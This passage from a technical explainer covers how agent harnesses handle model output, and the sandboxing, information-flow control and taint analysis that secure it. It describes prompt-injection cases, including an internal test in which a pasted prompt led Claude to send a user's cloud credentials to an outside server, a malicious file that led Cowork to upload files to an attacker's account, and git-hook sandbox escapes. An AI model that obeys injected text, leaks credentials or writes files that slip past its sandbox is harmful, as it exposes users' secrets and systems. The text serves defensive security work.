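
OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(text: str) -> float:
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("expression is too long")
    def value(node):
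        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
            return node.value
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
            return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
        raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")
    return value(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

The code has no branch for function names or variables, so either one raises an error. It also leaves out the power operator, with which a very short expression could make the program compute a number with billions of digits.

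Vanna, a library that answers questions about a database, had a similar flaw in its charting feature. The model wrote an SQL query, Vanna ran it, and the model then wrote Python code to plot the result. Vanna passed that code straight to `exec`. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) explains that the prompt for the chart code included both the user's question and the generated query, so either could carry an injection. Charts were on by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), a second record of the flaw, names the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection Flaw* (2024), Vanna's maintainer responded with a hardening guide telling users to expose the charting function only in a sandboxed environment.

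With a guide, everyone who installs the library has to do the work themselves. For ordinary charts, a simpler fix is to let the model choose a chart type and some columns while the shop's own code draws the chart. An analyst with an unusual question will still need a program, which has to run in a sandbox.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox limits a process from the outside, so the limits don't depend on what the program contains. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces most of these limits. A program has to go through the kernel, using a system call, to open a file or a connection.

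| What it restricts | How Linux does it | What the chart program gets |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The process receives its own view of the file system | The refund figures to read and one folder to write in |
| Network | The process has no network connection, or only one to a proxy that checks each destination | No connection |
| System calls | A filter called seccomp rejects calls the program doesn't need | No way to mount disks or inspect other processes |
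| Credentials | The harness clears the environment variables and hides key files | None |
| Resources | Control groups cap memory and the number of processes, and a timer ends the run | 1 GB and 60 seconds |

Bubblewrap, an open-source sandboxing program, can set up most of this in one command:

```
timeout 60 bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
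  --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/jobs/4812/in /in \
  --bind /srv/jobs/4812/out /out \
  /usr/bin/python3 /in/chart.py
```

Bubblewrap starts from an empty file system and adds only the listed directories, so the sandboxed code can't reach a folder the developer forgot to list. `--unshare-all` removes network access, among other things. The shop has to add the system-call filter and the memory cap separately. The harness runs the database query beforehand and puts the figures in `/in`, so the database login never enters the sandbox.

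### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating-system sandbox like this one wraps a single process and uses the programs already installed on the machine. A container packages a set of programs with their own file system, but usually shares the machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware.

| Type | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
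| Operating-system sandbox | Starts in a fraction of a second and needs little setup | A flaw in the shared kernel can let code out |
| Container | Gives every developer the same environment | Usually the same exposure to the kernel |
| Virtual machine | Strongest separation | Slower to start and harder to monitor |

Anthropic has used all three kinds of isolation. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, the chat service runs Claude's code in a container with gVisor, an ordinary program that acts as a second kernel between the code and the real one. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses an operating-system sandbox. Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, uses a virtual machine, partly because its users can't be expected to judge shell commands.

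At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic reports that the established isolation software held up in all these products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. This is a good reason to use existing sandbox software and keep custom additions small.

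### What Claude Code and Codex enforce by default

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have different defaults. The table draws on Claude Code's documentation from October 2026 and, for Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The same |
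| Network | Closed until someone allows a domain | Off |
| Read-only even inside writable folders | Claude's settings, shell startup files, editor settings, git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Enforcement on Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The model may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox should change both settings.

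When the sandbox is on, Claude Code shows 84% fewer permission prompts. That figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped.

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. In a test inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the request came from the user. With the default sandbox on, Claude could still have read the file, and only the block on network access could have stopped the upload, so it is safer to block access to the file as well.

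Both companies also offer ways to keep credentials away from the code. Codex's cloud version has a setup phase with access to the network and secrets. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent normally runs without a network connection. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the key only in requests to approved servers. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it contact expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

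### Harm through a permitted service

An agent needs access to some services to be of much use, and every permitted service can do more than the developer had in mind. Claude Cowork, for example, needed access to Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to that API using an attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted services.

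Anthropic now recommends treating a permitted domain as permission to use every function the domain offers. It fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token. The shop's engineers would face the same problem if they allowed a general code-hosting site, where anyone can open an account and receive data.

By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach other hosts through a permitted one. Inspecting that traffic requires a proxy that decrypts it, and the sandboxed programs must trust the proxy's certificate.

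### Written files are output too

If a sandbox lets an agent write anywhere in a project folder, the agent could write a git hook, a script that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before each commit. When an engineer later commits work from an ordinary terminal, git runs the script with all of the engineer's rights. A sandbox that works as designed doesn't prevent this if it applies only while the agent's command is running.

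Fadilpašić reported in July 2026 that leading coding agents can be exposed when a component outside the sandbox reads their output (*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

Developers should treat a written file as model output that has not reached its sink yet. Before allowing a write, they have to work out which programs will later interpret the file, and with whose rights. For the chart, the harness can accept a single ordinary file of limited size and confirm that it decodes as a PNG image. An interactive chart would be riskier because it is usually a web page containing scripts, which the manager's browser would run.

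Both coding agents make the best-known dangerous paths read-only, but this can't protect a project's tests and build scripts, which are programs that the agent has to edit. The team should therefore run these tests and scripts in a sandbox too, until someone has reviewed the agent's changes. Lists of protected paths can also have gaps. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that, on Linux, the company's separate sandbox program builds the list once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or copies later.

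Harnesses read files themselves, sometimes before the user has agreed to trust them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a newly opened project too early. In one case, a settings file in the project could define a command that ran at startup, before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user answers.

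### Labels for trust and secrecy

A sandbox applies the same network rule regardless of what the program has read. Fetching a public guide is harmless, but the same kind of request is a leak if the address contains a customer's name. Information-flow control can distinguish the two cases by attaching labels to data, combining the labels when data is combined, and checking them before an action.

*SPA* (2026) traces its two kinds of label to classic security models. Confidentiality labels, from the Bell–LaPadula model, keep secret data from reaching unauthorised people. Integrity labels, from Biba's model, keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

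An integrity label can be as simple as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. Data derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists:

```
payment log                {engineer, manager}
refund table               {manager, accountant}
report that uses both      {engineer, manager} ∩ {manager, accountant} = {manager}
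```

This would protect customer 17's $150 desk order. A product review is untrusted, so once the agent has read one, its next tool call is untrusted too, and the harness can refuse to cancel an order unless she confirms. But reading one review taints everything the agent does afterwards, including the lamp refund she did ask for.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of this by fixing the plan first. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a small program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values. For the lamp, the plan might be:

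```python
order = find_order(item="lamp")
fault = extract("What is wrong with the lamp?", order.messages)
request_refund(order.id, reason=fault)
```

Text planted in a message could change `fault`, but it couldn't add a line that cancels the desk order. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from. It checks those origins against a policy before each tool call, so it would detect, for example, an order number that came from a review.

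The design works with any model because it treats the model as a black box, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) counts as an advantage. The paper finds a weakness in the restricted form of Python used for plans. Features such as dynamic typing make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, which rules out strong guarantees about where information flows. *SPA* points out that detailed policies can express more than simple labels, but make the guarantees depend on whether someone wrote each tool's policy correctly and completely.

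A fixed plan works better for processing a refund than for an investigation, where each finding determines the next step. And if a line of the plan runs a shell command, the interpreter has no description of what that command will read or change.

### How Flowsh tracks a command

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shell for AI agents that applies information-flow control to commands. Even a short command can load scripts, launch other programs and contact servers that its text doesn't mention. Instead of trying to predict these effects, Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, observes what the command reads, and holds back its effects until they have been checked.

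Each command has one label, which it shares with every program it starts. The label begins as that of the agent's conversation and becomes stricter as the command takes in data:

```
label(command) = label(conversation)
               ⊔ label(arguments)
               ⊔ labels of all files opened
               ⊔ labels of all servers contacted
```

The symbol ⊔ means the combination described above, in which the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and its reader list contains only the names that appear on every input's list. Flowsh uses a small monitoring program in the Linux kernel to find out which files a command opens. All network traffic goes through a proxy, which reports each server before the command receives anything from it.

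In the team's tests, an untrusted command could write only to the working folder and the temporary folder. A network request could go out if the command was still trusted or if the destination was a permitted reader. Here is how that would work for one command from the shop's engineers:

| What the command does | Label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | Trusted, anyone may read | |
| Fetches a public troubleshooting guide | Untrusted, anyone may read | Allowed |
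| Opens the payment log | Untrusted, engineers and managers only | Allowed |
| Writes a summary in the working folder | No change | Allowed |
| Contacts another public website | No change | Blocked |

Flowsh handles files and requests differently because a request can't be taken back. The proxy checks each request before sending it. If the proxy blocks a request, the command continues without it, and the agent may ask the user to approve that destination for a later attempt. File changes go into a temporary layer over the real file system, and Flowsh checks them when the command ends. If a change breaks the policy, the user accepts or discards all the command's changes together, because keeping only some could leave the project inconsistent.

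The summary keeps its label. Flowsh stores labels with the files, outside the command's control, so an agent that opens the summary next week can still share it only with engineers and managers.

Flowsh's tracking is cautious. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, so if the command had opened the log before fetching the guide, Flowsh would have blocked that fetch too, even if the request contained nothing from the log. It also gives a whole website one label, which is awkward for a site such as GitHub that carries text from millions of people.

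### What Flowsh gains and costs

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public command-line benchmark. They ran every task three times and compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes and with a simple form of information-flow control that doesn't look inside commands.

In one setting, each system asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. A simulated approver always made the right decision.

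| System | Office tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The paper's headline result is that Flowsh needs 5.8 times fewer approvals than the most permissive sandbox on office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. That sandbox provides no guarantees, so in this setting it had to request approval for nearly everything. Compared with simple flow control, Flowsh only reduces approval requests on office tasks from 1.8 to 1.2. The Terminal-Bench result is more impressive, but the team labelled all of the benchmark's files as trusted and public, which removes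 most of the difficult cases for Flowsh.

To simulate attacks, Kim and colleagues planted text in emails, web pages and other sources, and made the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote as soon as the text reached it. In 39 of 45 such runs, Flowsh's first approval request was about the attack. The team hasn't tested whether people decide better with the information Flowsh gives them.

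In the other setting nobody was available to approve anything, as in an overnight job:

| System | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Simple flow control | 35.3% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 61.8% |

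None of the 40 attack runs against Flowsh succeeded. The attacks tried to overwrite protected files or send out private data, which are exactly what the policy forbids when untrusted data is involved. The result therefore mostly confirms that Flowsh enforces its policy, and it provides little evidence about what happens when data has the wrong label. For example, the team's configuration treats package repositories as trusted, so a malicious package from one of them would also be treated as trusted.

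In the office tasks, Flowsh without an approver completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted with confidential data. Diagnosing the shop's slow payments would combine both, because the logs contain customers' details and text from strangers. An agent running overnight would often get stuck until someone answered its questions in the morning.

The delay is modest by comparison. A single command took 0.4 to 1 second, up from less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

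The policy also makes a deliberate exception that lets the agent send confidential data anywhere as long as everything it has read is trusted, on the assumption that no attacker is directing it. The policy would therefore not stop a model that picks the wrong recipient by mistake. The shop could remove the exception, but this would lead to more approval requests.

Flowsh ends every process when its command finishes, and 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background. Its sandbox also blocks messages to outside programs, so an engineer's agent couldn't restart the payment service from inside it. The shop would have to offer the restart as a separate tool that takes no arguments and has its own check on who may use it.

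## How common the flaw is and how it is found

Flowsh follows untrusted data while a command is running. A developer can also follow untrusted values through the source code before running it. Security researchers call this taint analysis, and most of what they know about how often programs mishandle model output comes from it.

### Tracing a value from source to sink

The developer tells the analyser which places in the program are sources, where untrusted values enter. For an agent's tools, the sources are the arguments the model wrote. The analyser also needs a list of sinks and a list of sanitisers, which are operations that make a value safe for a particular sink. It marks every value from a source as tainted, along with anything computed from that value. If a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a suitable sanitiser, the analyser reports it.

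An early version of the shop's log tools might contain these five lines:

```
1  args = json.loads(model_output)
2  phrase = args["phrase"]
3  day = date.fromisoformat(args["day"])
4  subprocess.run(f"grep {phrase} /var/log/shop/app.log", shell=True)
5  subprocess.run(f"tail -n 50 /var/log/shop/{day}.log", shell=True)
```

The analyser marks `args` as tainted, and `phrase` and `day` inherit the mark. It therefore reports lines 4 and 5.

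Line 4 is a true finding, because the semicolon in "declined; retry later" would end the search command. Line 5 is a false alarm. The conversion in line 3 either raises an error or returns a date, which Python writes using only digits and hyphens, so `day` can't contain a shell operator.

The developer can stop the false alarm by adding the date conversion to the list of sanitisers. This takes care, because many checks don't make a value safe. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes an MCP server for editing text that confirms that a path is absolute (starts from the top of the file system) and then inserts it into a shell command. An absolute path can still contain a semicolon, so an analyser that accepted this check as a sanitiser would miss the flaw.

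Ordinary analysers also tend to lose track at the model. They can follow a customer's message until the code sends it off, but the answer comes back as a new value with no visible connection to the message. Declaring the tool's arguments as a source solves this, provided the analyser can find the tools. MCP servers register tools and route calls to them in many different ways. Hou and colleagues wrote rules for 10 forms of registration and 16 of routing, and their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, then works from both ends:

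```
candidates = {values the source can influence} ∩ {values that can influence a sink}
```

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known flaws in MCP servers. The best of four existing analysers found 11, and CodeQL, a widely used one, found only one with its default queries. A clean report from a general scanner may therefore mean only that the scanner didn't recognise the tools. The test set contained no safe servers, so these results don't measure false alarms.

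### Frameworks and finished agents

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, made the first systematic search for the flaw. Their tool, LLMSmith, looks for chains of function calls that lead from a framework's public functions to one that executes code. It extracted 51 such chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, and 13.7% of them were false alarms. The team found 20 vulnerabilities, 17 of which the frameworks' developers confirmed. They then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected and successfully attacked 17, all but one through code execution.

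A chain of calls shows that code can reach a dangerous function, or sink, but not that an untrusted value gets there. AgentFuzz, the system Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, therefore tests the program by running it. It has a model write ordinary-looking requests for each tool, measures how close each request comes to a sink, and revises the most promising ones. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value, such as an instruction to print the number 1, and reports a flaw only if that value arrives in a form that would run.

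AgentFuzz examined 828 places where 20 popular open-source agents call a sink. It found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and manual review confirmed all 34. The developers had often told the model to refuse dangerous requests, even though ordinary code could have checked the value.

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. This false-alarm rate is far worse than its 13.7% on frameworks, probably because frameworks contain functions built to run model-written code, so a chain that ends in one is usually a real flaw. In a finished application, many chains carry values that no user can influence. LLMSmith also matched function names as text, which linked functions that never call each other, and it recognised only three kinds of sink.

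Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, but they counted only flaws that one of the two tools had detected. Their check of 83 sink calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe is more informative. Users couldn't control the value in 78 of them, and four had effective sanitisers. The other was a real flaw, in which the agent stored the hostile text and executed it during a later exchange. If that sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed around ten flaws among the calls they didn't check, but that estimate is based on a single case.

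### Scans of MCP servers

Two studies from May 2026 scanned much larger collections. Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 server repositories and reviewed the 549 groups of findings that looked most dangerous. They confirmed 118 flaws in 87 servers. Of the flaws, 111 led to the execution of commands or code, five affected database queries and two were server-side request forgery.

During their first review, they rejected 216 groups. In 122 of these, the user's input didn't control where a request went, and in 53 the destination was fixed or came from a configuration file. In another 21, a local check made the shell command safe, as with the date in line 5.

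A check on model output would miss one confirmed flaw, in a server that retrieves security reports. The server takes a report's name from the model, fetches the report from a website and passes part of the response to `eval`, which executes it as code. Even if the model supplied a valid name, the server would run whatever code the website returned in that part of the response.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods. The system traces tool arguments through the source code, then a model-driven agent tries to reach each suspected sink. It counts a flaw only when it observes an effect. Across 39,884 repositories, it confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by publication. The study covers command injection, server-side request forgery and access to files outside the permitted directory. It excludes tools meant to run commands, since running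 commands is their normal use.

VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 safe servers and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones. However, 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all of those again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw the system doesn't check for, such as SQL injection.

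| System | What it scanned | Confirmed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with a web service | 34 flaws in 14 agents | 70% of agents |
| MCP-BiFlow | 15,452 MCP servers | 118 flaws in 87 servers | 0.56% of servers |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP servers | 106 flaws | At most 0.27% of servers |

The gap between 70% and well under 1% mostly reflects what each team scanned. The agents AgentFuzz tested are large programs that execute code and query databases for their users. The MCP scans covered almost any server on GitHub, and many of those have no dangerous sink. In Shi and colleagues' study of tool descriptions, only 5% of the sampled tools ran terminal commands. Both MCP figures are also minimums, because the teams counted only flaws they could confirm to a strict standard.

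The evidence above comes from open-source code, which anyone can scan, but the flaw also occurs in proprietary agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on two proprietary agent products that IBM's researchers tested in 2025. In both, model-written commands or code could do more on the company's servers than the developers had intended, and the isolation around them was weak. The researchers recommend sandboxes, permissions that depend on the user and the task, validation of tool calls, and better logs of what agents do. Companies may review private code more strictly, which could make their agents safer, but these cases show that strict internal review doesn't reliably catch such flaws. Two products are too few to estimate how common the flaws are in proprietary agents.

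### Testing a handler without a model

A developer can check whether a handler is safe by calling it directly with awkward arguments. If a model makes the call instead, it often tidies up a strange argument first, so a flawed handler can pass the test. Sun and colleagues met this problem repeatedly. The choice of model also greatly affects the results. When the team compared five models on the 130 vulnerable servers, the best combination triggered flaws in 88. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and judging the test prompts, the system triggered almost none, because the model refused the work.

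The `search_logs` handler should pass any phrase to grep as one unchanged argument. A short test can check this without starting grep at all:

```python
from datetime import date
from unittest.mock import patch
import pytest

PHRASES = ["declined; retry later", "can't pay", "charged $50 twice", "-20", "*.log"]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("phrase", PHRASES)
def test_phrase_stays_one_argument(phrase):
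    with patch("subprocess.run") as run:
        search_logs(phrase, date.today().isoformat())
    command = run.call_args.args[0]
    assert isinstance(command, list)
    assert not run.call_args.kwargs.get("shell")
    assert command[command.index("--") + 1] == phrase
```

The `patch` function replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that records its arguments. The test fails if the handler builds a single string, starts a shell, or puts the phrase where grep could treat it as an option. A fixed list of test phrases contains only what its author thought of, which is also the weakness of the command denylists on GitHub. The developer can add a few thousand random strings of printable characters and check the same three conditions.

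This test assumes that grep treats everything after `--` as data, so the developer should also run the real program on a small log file and look at the results. Other handlers need tests that suit their own sinks:

| Handler | Test argument | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Log search, with real grep | "declined; retry later" | Only the matching line comes back |
| Order search by surname | O'Brien | Only O'Brien's orders come back |
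| Report reader | A link inside the reports folder to a file outside it | The handler raises an error |
| Photo fetcher | The address of a test server on the same machine | The test server records no request |
| Refund service | Order 118735, with customer 17's token | The service refuses and sends nothing to the payment company |

The last test would reveal a missing ownership check, which taint analysis usually can't find. Hou and colleagues therefore exclude most authorisation flaws from their scan.

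For larger programs, developers can borrow a technique from AgentFuzz and have Python call a function of their choice whenever the program starts a process, opens a file or executes code. A test suite can use this to record each event and fail if a handler causes one it shouldn't.

These tests run in seconds and give the same result every time, so developers can run them after every code change. They don't show whether a model would ever produce a given argument, but a handler shouldn't depend on that. They can miss flaws that involve several steps, such as one tool saving a customer's note and another later inserting it into a command. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) is a system for testing such sequences of tools. A developer can also write a test that stores an awkward value through one handler and reads it back through the next.

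### From second place to tenth

Improper output handling fell down OWASP's list while these scans were finding new flaws. It ranked second in 2023, under the name "Insecure Output Handling" (*LLM02*). It was fifth in the 2025 edition and last of ten in the August 2026 edition.

The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them into categories. Invicti reports that the incident data counts for a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for the other three quarters.

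Such a mixture makes a single position hard to interpret. Suppose OWASP simply averaged the two rankings with those weights. An entry that came tenth in the vote and sixth in the incident record would score 9, and so would one that came eighth in the vote and twelfth in the record:

```
0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6   =  9
0.75 × 8  + 0.25 × 12  =  9
```

The two sources disagreed sharply in places. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, while misinformation would have ranked near the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for prompt injection's drop, which is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

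Output handling fell even though OWASP had widened the entry to include terminals, code editors and some chat clients. All else being equal, a wider definition should have brought in more incidents and votes.

### Why it fell

Neither the ranking nor the scans can show whether the flaw has become rarer. Earlier editions of the ranking used no incident data, and no team has scanned the same set of projects in two different years. The flaw may have declined, since developers have known the repairs for decades and some well-known cases, such as LangChain's calculator, were fixed long ago. But the scans do show that developers were still writing it into new software. MCP appeared only in late 2024, and Hou and colleagues put the number of servers at nearly 60,000 within 16 months, so the total number of flaws could have grown even if the share of affected projects fell.

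Invicti prefers the explanation that the other risks became more urgent while output handling stayed much the same. This fits the rise of excessive agency, since agents now have far more tools than they did in 2023. It fits less well with two entries further down the list, which each dropped a place but still overtook output handling.

A separate study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these two entries are also less common in practice. The researchers collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models. They labelled a random sample of 100, mostly from packages built around such models, with one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list.

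| Entry (2026 name) | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Advisories in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The order at the bottom of OWASP's 2026 list clearly doesn't match how often these flaws appear in GitHub advisories. Output handling had twelve advisories, while the three entries directly above it had one in total. The comparison is imperfect, because GitHub advisories describe faults in code and so would rarely record misinformation, and because hidden context exposure now covers more than it did in 2025.

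The same study supports a third explanation, that people now file the same event under a different heading. Of the 12 advisories labelled as output handling, 10 also had the label for prompt injection, 8 had the one for excessive agency, and 7 had both. That means 11 of the 12 had at least one of those two labels:

```
10 + 8 − 7 = 11
```

If each advisory could have only one label, output handling might have had anywhere from one to twelve advisories, depending on which label the classifier chose. OWASP's definitions of the two entries overlap, so an advisory can fit both. OWASP has also had a separate list for agents since December 2025, and reviewers can classify such cases there too.

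These events are also recorded under ordinary categories. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error in their advisories, and the most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and the unsafe rebuilding of program objects from received data. In the labelled sample, operating-system command injection appeared nine times with the label for supply-chain risk, five times with excessive agency and three times with output handling. GitHub's records have no field for whether a model was involved. If the shop reported the unsafe `grep` line as command injection, nobody counting the records later could tell that the dangerous text came from a model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 116 cases by a different scheme, with one category for "LLM-in-the-loop" flaws and one for flaws in the surrounding ecosystem.

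Because the labels overlap, refiling plausibly caused at least part of the fall. But Shifat and colleagues used their own sample and the older definitions, so their figures can't establish how OWASP's classifiers sorted the 6,639 incidents. To find out, someone would have to give each incident every label that fits and count how many involved model output reaching a sink unchecked. Finding out whether the flaw is becoming rarer would instead require repeating the MCP scans on the same servers and on new ones, with the same tools and the same standard for confirming a flaw.
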